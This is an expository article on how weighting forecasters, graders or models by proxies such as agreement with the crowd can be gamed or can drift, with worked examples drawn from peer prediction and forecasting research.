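# Gaming and drift when people and models are weighted by a proxy such as agreement

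## Weights, proxies and the two ways they fail

Proxy-based weighting combines judgments by giving more weight to people or models that score higher on a measurable stand-in for good judgment. Forecasting platforms, peer-graded courses, online reputation systems and scientific institutions all use some version of it, usually because they can't observe the quality they care about when they assign the weights.

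Suppose a hundred people each estimate the probability that an event will happen within ten years. Their answers run from 2% to 70%, and a ministry needs one number for a plan it will sign this month. A plain average gives careless and careful forecasters equal weight. Discussion may not resolve the disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament on threats to human survival in which specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with outstanding records) argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group materially changed the other's views. So the ministry has to look for signs of who is likely to forecast well.

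The *target* is the quality that a weight should track, which is accuracy here and honesty or trustworthiness elsewhere. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target, such as agreement with other people. A *proxy-based weight* is the influence that a proxy score gives a person or model over the joint result. *Gaming* means acting to raise one's proxy score without improving on the target. *Drift* is a weakening of the link between proxy and target, over time or with use, whether or not anyone intends it. An *anchor* is something outside the participants' own reports that ties a weight to its target, such as spot checks against known answers or a core of members whom the organiser trusts on other grounds.

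### Scoring against the outcome

When outcomes are available, organisers can grade forecasters well with a *proper scoring rule*, a score for probability forecasts that is best in expectation when forecasters report what they truly believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier as the first to look, in 1950, for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The Brier score is (p − y)², the squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

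Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and honestly reports 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 raises it to 0.25. In general, a person who believes q and reports p expects a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q, so honesty minimizes the expected penalty. If the penalty were the plain distance |p − y|, the person who believes 70% would expect 0.42 for reporting honestly and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

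For the ministry's question, the outcome y will not exist for up to ten years. A promise to pay by Brier score at the end might keep people honest today, but it yields no weights today. A single outcome is also weak evidence of skill. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 0.9 beats one who says 0.7 whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. Over a hundred independent questions of this kind, the forecaster who says 0.7 comes out ahead about 98% of the time. In line with this, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) advises organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least a hundred questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%.

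An organiser without that option can weight people by their record on other questions. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) applies such a rule to 694,442 forecasts that 9,480 people made in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The rule uses each person's accuracy and frequency of updating, both rescaled to run from 0.1 to 1, so the lowest scorer on each measure gets a tenth of the weight of the highest.

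But accuracy on other questions is itself a proxy. By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the survival tournament's 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, compared people's accuracy on those with their views on long-run risk. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that the correlations were all close to zero. The short-run record therefore gives little support to either side of the long-run dispute, and nobody can check whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy until the long-run outcomes are known. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds the same shortage of resolved forecasts in predictions of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. It recommends tournaments on intermediate milestones, which would give forecasters longer records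 but wouldn't show how far skill on milestones carries over to the final question.

### Goodhart's law

Proxies of every kind run into a difficulty that bears the name of the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing on British monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, which Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) quote in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". ("Target" in that slogan means the thing people aim at, which in the vocabulary above is the proxy.)

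*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. Two of them require only selection. Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting high scorers on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise, so the top-ranked of a hundred forecasters is probably good and probably also lucky. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches scores at which the usual relationship between the proxy and its target no longer holds. For example, a forecaster who revises weekly may be attentive, but an account that revises every ten minutes is likely to be a script. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between these two mechanisms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Bayes' rule can correct for noise within the familiar range, but a sharp break outside it is harder to anticipate.

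In causal Goodhart, the organiser's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, an organiser might notice that accurate forecasters revise often and send everybody daily reminders to revise. This may produce more revisions without improving accuracy. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals, such as forecasters who pad their explanations after learning that long ones get more weight. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this variant with Campbell's law, the principle that the more a social indicator is used in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

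Gaming belongs under the adversarial heading. The regressional loss is there from the first day, so it is neither gaming nor drift. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether Goodhart's original law was about this kind of loss at all. That seems fair as a point about naming, but anyone who sets weights still has to allow for the loss, which is easy to calculate in the simplest case.

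### Proxy equals target plus noise

Write a person's proxy score as M = G + X, where G is the target and X is noise. Let G and X be independent, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected target value of someone with score m is then

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)) = m/2.

A person who scores 2 on the proxy has an expected score of 1 on the target. Half of the apparent advantage is noise, even though nobody has cheated. About 8% of the people who score 2 are below average on the target. Among a hundred people, the highest proxy score will be around 3.5. The person with that score has an expected target score of about 1.8, while the best judge in the group has a target score of about 2.5.

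The proxy is still useful, because higher scorers are better on average, and an organiser who knows the two variances can halve every score before turning it into a weight. That correction depends on the normal distribution, though. Suppose that one account in a hundred also gets 10 extra points through an error unrelated to skill. An account that scores 2 still has an expected target value of about 1, but one that scores 10 is almost certainly faulty, and its expected target value is 0.

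In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of optimising a measure depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal and strong when it does harm, and they show that long tails make harm possible. Majka and El-Mhamdi later drop the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. Dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails, but they construct a case in which over-optimisation occurs when the goal has light tails and the discrepancy has heavy ones.

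A proxy can also be informative mainly at the low end of its range. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), selecting forecasts by the scored quality of their written explanations removed weak forecasts but did little to distinguish among the rest. Such a score is somewhat useful for screening people out but hardly helps to rank those who remain.

People may also put effort, A, into raising only the proxy, so that M = G + X + A. If everyone makes the same effort, the ranking doesn't change and the only loss is the effort itself. The damage comes from differences in effort between people. If A also has variance 1 and is independent of skill and noise, a score 2 points above the average implies an expected target value of only 0.67. If weaker judges put in more effort than stronger ones, the expected value is lower still, falling to 0.5 when the covariance between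 G and A is −0.5. In general, the slope of expected target value on score is (Var(G) + Cov(G, A)) / Var(M). When Var(G) is 1, a covariance below −1 makes the slope negative, so the people with the most weight are on average the worst judges.

An organiser can respond by giving the proxy less weight, which also shrinks the reward for A, but that decision is hard to keep to. In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik study a designer who commits in advance to a flatter rule. Afterwards, taking people's behaviour as given, the designer would do better by putting more weight on the data. Without the commitment, the designer does so, and manipulation becomes worthwhile again.

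### How drift arises without cheating

The population can change, either in who is judging or in what they are judging. Atanasov and Himmelstein put the correlation between a forecaster's accuracy on two random halves of the same question pool at about 0.74, and from one season to the next at about 0.45. In the survival tournament, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate on the resolved questions overall, but on four questions about AI progress the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, against 24.6% for the experts. Four questions are a small sample, but a weight based on older records in geopolitics would have favoured the wrong group on them.

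Weights can also feed back into the data the organiser computes them from. Suppose sixty of the hundred forecasters say 30% and forty say 60%, for an average of 42%. Assuming that agreement indicates accuracy, the organiser weights each person by the inverse of the squared distance between their forecast and the average, then recomputes the average with those weights. Without any new information about the event, the average falls to 37%. A second round lowers it to 32% and gives the sixty 94% of the weight.

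Researchers in machine learning study loops like this as *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes how deploying a model changes the distribution of data, so that the model's parameters are most likely no longer the best choice. One type of loop in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) works through sampling. Some groups supply less data in each round and in extreme cases disappear from it, much as forecasters with negligible weight might stop taking part. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) points to earlier results in which fresh or accumulated real data acted as an anchor, stabilising models that would otherwise have learned from their own effects.

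A proxy can also fail through *correlated error*, a mistake that several judges share because they rely on the same source, habit or training data. If each of n judges has error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). For a hundred judges, this is 0.01σ² if their errors are independent, but 0.307σ² if the correlation is 0.3, which is about what three independent judges would achieve. As judges share more of their errors, their agreement can rise while their joint accuracy falls, so a proxy based on agreement can improve as the target gets worse. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of twenty equally skilled forecasters, nineteen of whom make the same forecast. The twentieth may be the only one who adds information beyond what the others provide.

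### Old data and published rules

A proxy that identifies experts well in old data can work badly once people know they are being weighted by it. Most of the evidence that Atanasov and Himmelstein review comes from tournaments that rewarded accuracy, so participants had little reason to raise any other score. Atanasov and Himmelstein suspect that questionnaires about thinking style already work less well because they are well known, and respondents learn which answers make them look good.

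*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018) describes a field experiment in Kenya that directly measured how much a prediction rule's performance falls when its formula is disclosed. The researchers built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them if it classed them as, say, high earners. They first paid participants to change single habits, which showed how hard each habit was to fake. Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls, and manipulation was easier for people who described themselves as tech-savvy, which is the uneven A of the example above. The researchers then compared a standard prediction rule with one that allowed for these differences in difficulty, and showed the formula to some participants and not to others. In the 2023 version of the paper, disclosure cut the performance of the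 standard rule by 17% and that of the adjusted rule by 6%.

Old data alone would have favored the standard rule. The appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) gives predicted errors for rules that guess income. When the formula is secret, the standard rule's error is slightly lower than the adjusted rule's, at $3.57 against $3.58. When the formula is public, the standard rule's error rises to $3.88 and the adjusted rule's to only $3.59. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the general lesson that a positive correlation between proxy and target in past data does not establish that the choice with the highest proxy value is also best for the target, so designers have to test a proxy under the selection pressure it will face in use.

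## Weighting forecasters by how closely they agree with the crowd

A ministry that has a hundred forecasts but no outcomes can still compare the forecasts with each other. If it has asked the same people a few dozen questions, it can count how often each person agrees with the rest and give the most weight to those who agree most often. This requires no *ground truth*, the correct answer or actual outcome used to check a judgment, so the ministry can measure agreement on the day the forecasts come in. But a crowd can be wrong, and a forecaster who knows something the crowd doesn't will often disagree with it.

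### Why accurate people agree more

Take a set of yes-or-no questions. A forecaster gets each one right with probability p, a peer gets it right with probability q, and their errors are independent. They give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + p(2q − 1).

When the peers' accuracy, q, is above one half, a forecaster's agreement with them rises with the forecaster's own accuracy, p. Among peers who are right 70% of the time, a forecaster who is right 80% of the time agrees with them on 62% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees on 54%. Among peers who are right only 40% of the time, the same two forecasters agree on 44% and 48%, so the worse forecaster gets the larger weight. The difference in agreement between two forecasters is their difference in accuracy multiplied by 2q − 1. A 20-point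 gap in accuracy therefore produces an 8-point gap in agreement when q is 0.7, and a 2-point gap when q is 0.55.

A large crowd makes the eight-point gap easy to see. If thousands of independent peers are each right 70% of the time, about 70% of them agree with a forecaster on each question the forecaster gets right, and about 30% on each question the forecaster gets wrong. The forecaster's average agreement is then almost exactly 0.3 plus 0.4 times the share of questions they got right, so an organiser could work out everyone's marks without an answer key.

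### Tests on doctors and forecasters

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) showed mathematically in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* that more accurate people have higher expected average agreement with everyone else in a pool. This holds as long as the pool's average accuracy stays above one half no matter which two people are left out for comparison. The researchers then checked the prediction on four existing datasets with known answers.

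| Task | Judges | Cases | Rank correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Finding melanoma in images of skin | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting geopolitical events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Saying which of two US cities is larger | 99 participants | 1,000 | 0.84 |

The researchers also ranked judges by agreement on one batch of cases and tested them on another. About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to pick out good judges. Groups of three whose members agreed more with each other also made better majority decisions. Good judges tended to resemble each other, while poor judges went wrong in many different ways.

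These correlations are strong, but the forecasting set is favourable because it contains only people who answered all 94 questions, and they are probably more diligent than most. The organiser also has to know from some other source that the pool is right more often than not, because the members of a crowd agree with each other as much when everyone is right 30% of the time as when everyone is right 70% of the time.

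When questions differ in difficulty, agreement with peers can fail to track accuracy even if the peers' average accuracy is above one half. Kurvers and colleagues call a case "kind" if the majority gets it right and "wicked" if the majority gets it wrong, and in their data agreement was associated with accuracy only on the kind cases. Suppose 80 questions are kind, with 80% of peers right on each, and 20 are wicked, with 30% right. The peers' average accuracy is 70%. One forecaster is right on 80% of both types, and so 80% overall. Another is right on 90% of the kind questions and 20% of the wicked ones, or 76% overall. The first agrees with the peers 62% of the time and the second 72%. Weighting by agreement would therefore give more weight to the less accurate forecaster, who does especially badly on the wicked questions, where an organiser may most need help.

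Plain agreement also gives credit for matches that take no skill. In the breast cancer set, 17% of the cases were cancers. If a typical reader flags 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy patients, two such readers agree on about 80% of the images. A reader who always answers "no cancer" agrees with either of them on 78%. Kurvers and colleagues suggest that later work could use a statistic that removes the agreement expected by chance.

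### Scoring probabilities against the crowd

Most forecasting tournaments collect probabilities. Atanasov and Himmelstein consider the measure used by Kurvers and colleagues a poor fit for such data because it counts every forecast above 50% as a "yes", treating 51% and 99% alike. A *proxy scoring rule* keeps the probabilities. It scores a forecast as an ordinary scoring rule would, but uses an estimate of the event's probability in place of the outcome. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) proposes a quadratic version, in which a forecaster who reports r when the estimate is c receives 1 − (r − c)².

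The estimate c can be wrong on individual questions, but it must be unbiased. Let t be the true probability of the event. If c equals t on average, the expected value of (r − c)² for a report r is (r − t)² plus the variance of c. The report affects only the first term, as with the ordinary Brier score, so the best report is t. If c is too high by b on average, the best report is t + b.

The mean of the crowd's forecasts tends to lie too close to 50%, so it is not quite such an estimate. Witkowski and colleagues explain why with a coin that comes up heads either 80% or 20% of the time, each equally likely beforehand. Two people each flip it once in private. Anyone who sees heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 68%. If both see heads, both report 68%, but their combined evidence supports 76%. Their average is too close to 50% because each has evidence the other lacks. If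 both had watched the same flip, 68% would be right. The organiser can correct this by moving the mean m away from 50% using m²/(m² + (1 − m)²), which turns 70% into about 84%. The right size of the correction depends on how much evidence people share, which the organiser usually doesn't know.

Witkowski and colleagues tested the rule on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, which supplied geopolitical forecasts to the US intelligence community. They took 210 pairs of forecasters with at least 60 questions in common and asked which member of each pair was better. Proxy scores on 30 questions picked the same person as scores based on real outcomes on 30 other questions 65% of the time. Outcome scores are also unreliable, since two separate sets of 30 questions agreed on the better forecaster only 71% of the time. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that proxy scores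 on 30 questions identify the truly better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for outcome scores. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than outcome scores, presumably because luck has a large effect on so few outcomes.

Organisers can also compute proxy scores on the very questions they want to answer. When Witkowski and colleagues did so, the scores predicted who would be more accurate on those 30 questions in 71% of cases, as often as real scores from 30 other questions did. This suits a ministry that wants weights for questions that are still open. But if someone is right about an open question when the crowd is wrong, their dissent lowers their weight on that question too.

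### Correcting for a crowd that errs

A *surrogate scoring rule* scores forecasts against a reference answer that is often wrong, and corrects for its error rate. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, build the reference from other people's reports and estimate its error rates from patterns across many questions. After the correction, a forecaster's average score equals the score they would have received against the real outcome.

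Suppose that the reference answer is wrong 30% of the time in either direction and that a forecaster reports 0.9. The ordinary Brier penalty is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. When the reference answer is "yes", the corrected penalty is

(0.7 × 0.01 − 0.3 × 0.81) / (1 − 0.3 − 0.3) = −0.59.

When the reference answer is "no", the same formula with 0.01 and 0.81 exchanged gives 1.41. If the event happens, the reference answer is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, so the average penalty is 0.7 × (−0.59) + 0.3 × 1.41 = 0.01, the same penalty the forecaster would get if scored against the true outcome. Single scores vary widely and can be negative, so the method needs many questions for the variation to average out.

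Liu and colleagues assume that the questions are similar beforehand and that people's beliefs are independent once the outcome is given. The organiser must also know which outcome is more common across the set. A crowd that is usually right about events that mostly fail to happen produces the same reports as a crowd that is usually wrong about events that mostly happen. The organiser can tell the two apart by knowing that most of the events are unlikely. This is very little information, but without it the scores could be reversed, as they were for q = 0.4.

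Atanasov and Himmelstein report that across 14 datasets, surrogate scores tracked real accuracy slightly better than proxy scores did. Proxy scores have the advantage of not requiring a model of the crowd's errors.

### An experiment that tracked the same people

Forecasters in tournaments choose their own questions and revise their forecasts at different times, which makes them hard to compare. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, by Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, describes an experiment that avoided this problem by asking everyone about the same events at the same times. The main analysis covers 175 people who took part in all five rounds, which were three weeks apart. They forecast outcomes such as the US presidential election, the price of Bitcoin and the number of new COVID-19 cases.

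Their proxy is an expected Brier score, which is the average of the penalties a forecaster would get under each possible outcome, weighted by the crowd's probabilities. Their version of the Brier score adds the squared errors for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. In the researchers' example, a doctoral student gives a 15% chance of finishing a dissertation by the end of the year and a panel of experts gives 25%. The student would score 1.445 by finishing in time and 0.045 by not finishing, so the expected score is 0.25 × 1.445 + 0.75 × 0.045 = 0.395. Of this, 0.375 comes from the experts' uncertainty and would be the same for anyone answering the question. The remaining 0.02 comes from the distance between 15% and 25%. The score therefore ranks people who answer the same questions by how far their forecasts are from the crowd's.

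Across people, expected and real scores correlated at 0.66. Some of that correlation could come from using the same questions for both scores, so Himmelstein and colleagues also split the 11 events into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. Expected scores on one group correlated with real scores on the other at 0.43 on average. They note that real scores on the first group would have predicted real scores on the second only slightly better.

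Selecting people by the expected score reduced the number of people needed but did not make the crowd's forecast more accurate. The single highest-ranked person was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group, and the same was broadly true of people drawn at random from the top 50. The researchers attribute this to removing people who make large errors. Like the quality scores for written explanations, the expected scores separated poor forecasters from the rest better than they separated the good from the very good. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023), the published account of the experiment, likewise claims only that a few well-chosen people can approximate a much larger crowd.

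### Keeping the top tenth

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, found gains in accuracy using *peer prediction*, a family of methods that score a report by its statistical relation to other people's reports, without ground truth. Researchers designed most of these methods to pay people for honest answers, and Wang and colleagues reuse the payments as estimates of skill.

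1. Give every forecaster a score, using one of five peer prediction methods and all the forecasts.
2. Rank the forecasters by that score.
3. On each question, keep only the highest-ranked people who answered it. The number kept is a tenth of the whole pool or ten people, whichever is larger.
4. Average their forecasts, either plainly or with a push away from 50%.

Proxy and surrogate scores are two of the five methods. The other three measure how often pairs of people match and correct for chance matches. *Correlated agreement* subtracts the match rate expected if two people's answers were unrelated. In the mammogram example, it gives a typical reader 0.14 and the reader who always says "no cancer" exactly 0. *Peer truth serum* divides each match by how common the answer is, so matching on a rare answer counts for more. *Determinant mutual information* puts two people's joint answers into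 a two-by-two table and takes its determinant, which is zero when the answers are unrelated. It then multiplies the determinants from two separate batches of questions.

Wang and colleagues compared the procedure on 14 datasets with four other methods that also work without known outcomes. These were the plain average, an average pushed away from 50%, a statistical model that estimates the answers and people's reliability together ("variational inference"), and "minimal pivoting", which uses people's predictions of what others will say. They used Brier scores from 0 to 2, where lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.5. Across all 14 datasets, the plain average scored 0.290, the pushed average 0.317 and variational inference 0.315. The new procedure with plain averaging scored between 0.221 and 0.230, depending on the peer prediction method. Minimal pivoting was possible on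 only seven datasets, where it averaged 0.42, compared with 0.32 to 0.34 for the new procedure.

The five methods mostly kept the same forecasters, and none was clearly best. Results varied much more between datasets than between methods.

| Dataset | People | Majority right | Plain average | Pushed average | Variational inference | Plain average of selected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
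| G1 (Good Judgment Project) | 1,409 | 90% | 0.206 | 0.116 | 0.213 | 0.122–0.137 |
| H2 (Hybrid Forecasting Competition) | 551 | 86% | 0.184 | 0.174 | 0.325 | 0.187–0.196 |
| M1c (MIT) | 33 | 74% | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.000 | 0.107–0.114 |
| M2 (MIT) | 39 | 61% | 0.480 | 0.500 | 0.841 | 0.434–0.474 |
| M4a (MIT) | 20 | 62% | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.733 | 0.522–0.536 |

The procedure is attractive mainly because it rarely does very badly. Variational inference, by contrast, was perfect on M1c but did far worse on M2 than always forecasting 50%, and an organiser who has no outcome data can't tell in advance which case applies.

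On the four Good Judgment sets, much of the gain over the plain average doesn't require weights. The plain average scores about 0.16, and pushing it away from 50% improves the score to 0.08. Taking a plain average of selected people also gives a score between 0.08 and 0.09, and doing both gives about 0.07. Selection helps most clearly on some of the MIT sets, where pushing the average away from 50% usually makes it worse.

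Selection helped only a little on the three sets from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and not at all on one of them, H2. Wang and colleagues suggest that people there answered too few questions, roughly 28 to 37 each, for the scores to be reliable. Yet 20 to 30 decisions were enough for Kurvers and colleagues, whose judges all faced the same cases. People in the competition answered different subsets of the questions, so any two of them had fewer in common. On M4a, every version of the procedure did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, while the plain average did slightly better than that forecast. The majority's low accuracy can't fully explain this, because the majority was right about as often on M2, where selection helped a little. Keeping ten people from a pool of 20 also means keeping half the crowd, so selection can't change the forecast much.

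### When people share a source

All five methods assume that, given the outcome, one person's error is independent of another's. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) rely on a similar condition in *How wise is the crowd*, an analysis of everyday reasoning. They argue that it is reasonable to infer from people's agreement alone that they are right and competent, if their estimates are independent and unbiased. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *The Crowding of Wisdom*, their studies also found that people do make this inference, treating common answers as likely to be accurate and those who give them as likely to be competent.

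Suppose that six of ten forecasters copy their answers from one source, which is right 60% of the time. The other four work independently and are each right 80% of the time. A copier always agrees with the other five copiers and agrees with each independent forecaster 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56). The copier's average agreement is therefore (5 × 1 + 4 × 0.56)/9 = 0.80. An independent forecaster agrees with each copier 56% of the time and with each of the other three independents 68% of the time, for an average of (6 × 0.56 + 3 × 0.68)/9 = 0.60.

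The worse forecasters score much higher, even though the group's average accuracy is 0.68, which passes the test of exceeding one half. Allowing for chance doesn't help, because if "yes" and "no" are equally common, correlated agreement subtracts 0.5 from every score, leaving 0.30 for the copiers and 0.10 for the rest. An organiser who keeps the six highest scorers has six copies of one source and is right 60% of the time. A majority vote among the four independent forecasters, with ties settled by a coin toss, would be right 90% of the time.

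The copiers can score highest without being a majority. With three copiers and seven independents, the copiers average 0.66 and the independents 0.64. A simple majority vote of all ten would be right about 88% of the time, while the three top scorers are right 60% of the time, so weighting by agreement is much worse here than not weighting at all. With two copiers, the ranking is correct again.

Kurvers and colleagues simulated dependence between judges, and agreement still indicated accuracy in nearly all of their conditions. They made everyone follow a single "opinion leader" to the same degree, which weakens the signal for the whole group without favouring anybody. They warn that the link between agreement and accuracy can break down when some subgroups share more errors than others, but report no sign of this in their four datasets. Wang and colleagues advise caution when forecasters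 confer before answering, and when they are machine predictors trained on similar data with similar methods, as many language models are.

An organiser who knows about the copying can correct for it by counting the six copiers as one forecaster. The source then has an average agreement of 0.56 and the independents 0.65, which is the right order. Exact copies are easy to find, but people who read the same newspaper and still think for themselves are harder to deal with, because two forecasters may agree often either because they share a source or because both are good. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a measure that avoids this problem, which is how much less accurate the crowd would be without a given person. Copiers score badly because removing one of them changes little, but the measure can only be calculated once outcomes are known.

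### What the forecasters knew

Hardly any of this evidence involves people who stood to gain by agreeing. The Kurvers, Witkowski and Wang teams each scored judgments that earlier projects had already collected. The radiologists had instructions to diagnose as they would in their clinics. The Good Judgment forecasters received ordinary Brier scores, computed from real outcomes, as feedback. Himmelstein and colleagues gathered new forecasts but paid bonuses to the most accurate forecasters, with none for closeness to the crowd.

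The correlations therefore describe agreement that was a by-product of trying to be right. They support using agreement weights when a ministry collects forecasts first, pays for accuracy where it can, and computes the weights once, without announcing them. They are much weaker evidence for using the weights on a platform that publishes the rule or reuses it every season, since people whose weight depends on agreement have a reason to report what they expect others to say. The theory doesn't resolve this problem, because Wang and colleagues assume truthful reports when they prove that their scores rank people by accuracy, and Witkowski and colleagues leave the effect of the incentives to future work. Witkowski and colleagues also acknowledge that when the stand-in estimate comes from the forecasters themselves, there are stable patterns of behaviour in which people do not report what they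 believe.

Forecasters can game agreement weights without coordinating, because anyone who wants to agree more can copy whatever source seems most popular, such as a well-known forecasting site or a widely used chatbot. In the group of ten, three people doing this are enough to put the copiers ahead. The four or five most accurate forecasters can then see that working independently reduces their influence. The field experiment in Kenya measured how much worse a scoring rule performed when participants learned its formula, and the same design would work here. An organiser could tell half of the forecasters that agreement sets their weight, tell the others nothing, and compare how well agreement predicts accuracy in each half once the questions resolve.

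## Paying people for reports that match their peers'

Peer prediction was originally used to reward people according to how well their reports agree with their peers'. Peer grading is a standard example. The staff of a large online course can't mark every essay, so students mark each other's work. To encourage careful reading, the organiser gives students credit for how well they mark, which *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) calls "meta-grading". Staff haven't read most of the essays, so the organiser judges each student's mark by comparing it with another student's mark for the same essay.

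Suppose half the essays are good and half are bad, and two students mark each one. A student who reads an essay carefully judges it correctly 80% of the time, and the two students' errors are independent.

### Paying for a match

The simplest rule, *output agreement*, pays both graders if they give the same mark and neither if they don't. Two honest graders match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of essays. A grader who thinks an essay is good expects an honest partner to agree at that rate, so a grader whose partner is honest does best by being honest too. But two graders who always say "good" match every time without reading anything, and neither would gain by changing alone. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, a stable pattern in which everyone earns well from reports that carry no information.

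Matching can still produce useful data. In the ESP game, two players see the same image, type words separately and score when they both type the same word. The game has collected labels for more than a hundred million images. But a player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the partner may not know the species. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) prove that matching has a stable equilibrium in which people report the best answer supported by their common knowledge, meaning what both know, what each knows the other knows, and so on. A student who spots a subtle flaw while grading an essay therefore has no reason to lower the mark unless they can rely on their partner to spot it too.

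They also prove that, without assumptions about what people know, no method of comparing reports can guarantee anything more specific than common knowledge. Uninformative equilibria are also nearly impossible to avoid.

Graders can even agree on a mark that both know is wrong, as one of Waggoner and Chen's examples shows when adapted to grading. Suppose 40% of essays are good, 35% have a subtle flaw that makes them bad, and 25% have an obvious one. Ann always knows whether an essay is bad, but not whether its flaw is obvious. Ben notices only obvious flaws, so when he sees none, he thinks the essay is more likely good than bad (53% to 47%) and says "good". When Ann sees a bad essay, she works out that Ben will say "good" with probability 58%, so she says "good" too. Ben then realises that Ann always says "good" and does the same, even when the flaw is obvious, so they both call every essay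 good although 60% are bad.

Standards can also drift when graders do read the essays. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study graders whose impression of an essay can take many values but who can only report "high" or "low". Suppose the average impression is 0 and the teacher sets the pass mark at 0.1. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should pass the essay. But part of that impression is noise, so the grader expects the partner's impression to be closer to average, with only a 48% chance of exceeding 0.1. The grader does better by failing the essay. When borderline graders do this, the effective pass mark rises, perhaps to 0.13 and then 0.16, until everyone fails every essay. A pass mark below the average drifts down until everyone passes every essay. In this model, the pass mark stays the same only if it is exactly at the average,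 and even then any small disturbance starts it drifting.

### The original peer prediction mechanism

Paying people simply for matching a peer biases their reports toward whatever most people say. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced the peer prediction mechanism to correct this bias. In a version of the paper's example, half of the essays are good, and readers like 85% of the good ones and 45% of the bad ones. A reader who dislikes an essay still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next reader will like it. If the organiser pays for matching, the reader who disliked the essay will claim to have liked it.

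The mechanism works as follows.

1. The organiser starts with the probabilities just given.
2. The first grader reports "liked" or "disliked".
3. The organiser turns the report into a forecast of what a second grader will say. The forecast probability of "liked" is 71% if the first grader reports "liked" and 54% if the first grader reports "disliked".
4. The organiser scores the forecast against the second grader's report, using a proper scoring rule, and pays the first grader the score.

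With a logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A grader who disliked the essay and reports this honestly expects a score of 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69. A false report of "liked" would lower the expected score to 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75. The honest report therefore has the higher expected payment, even though the grader's opinion is probably in the minority. The organiser can add a constant to make the payments positive and multiply them to make careful reading worth the effort. Neither change removes the incentive to be honest.

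This makes honesty the best reply only to other honest graders. If everyone always reports "liked", each grader scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) point out in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that truth-telling typically isn't the best-paid equilibrium of such mechanisms. To counter collusion, Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison grader at random after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and funding each grader's payment from another's so that the whole group can't gain at once.

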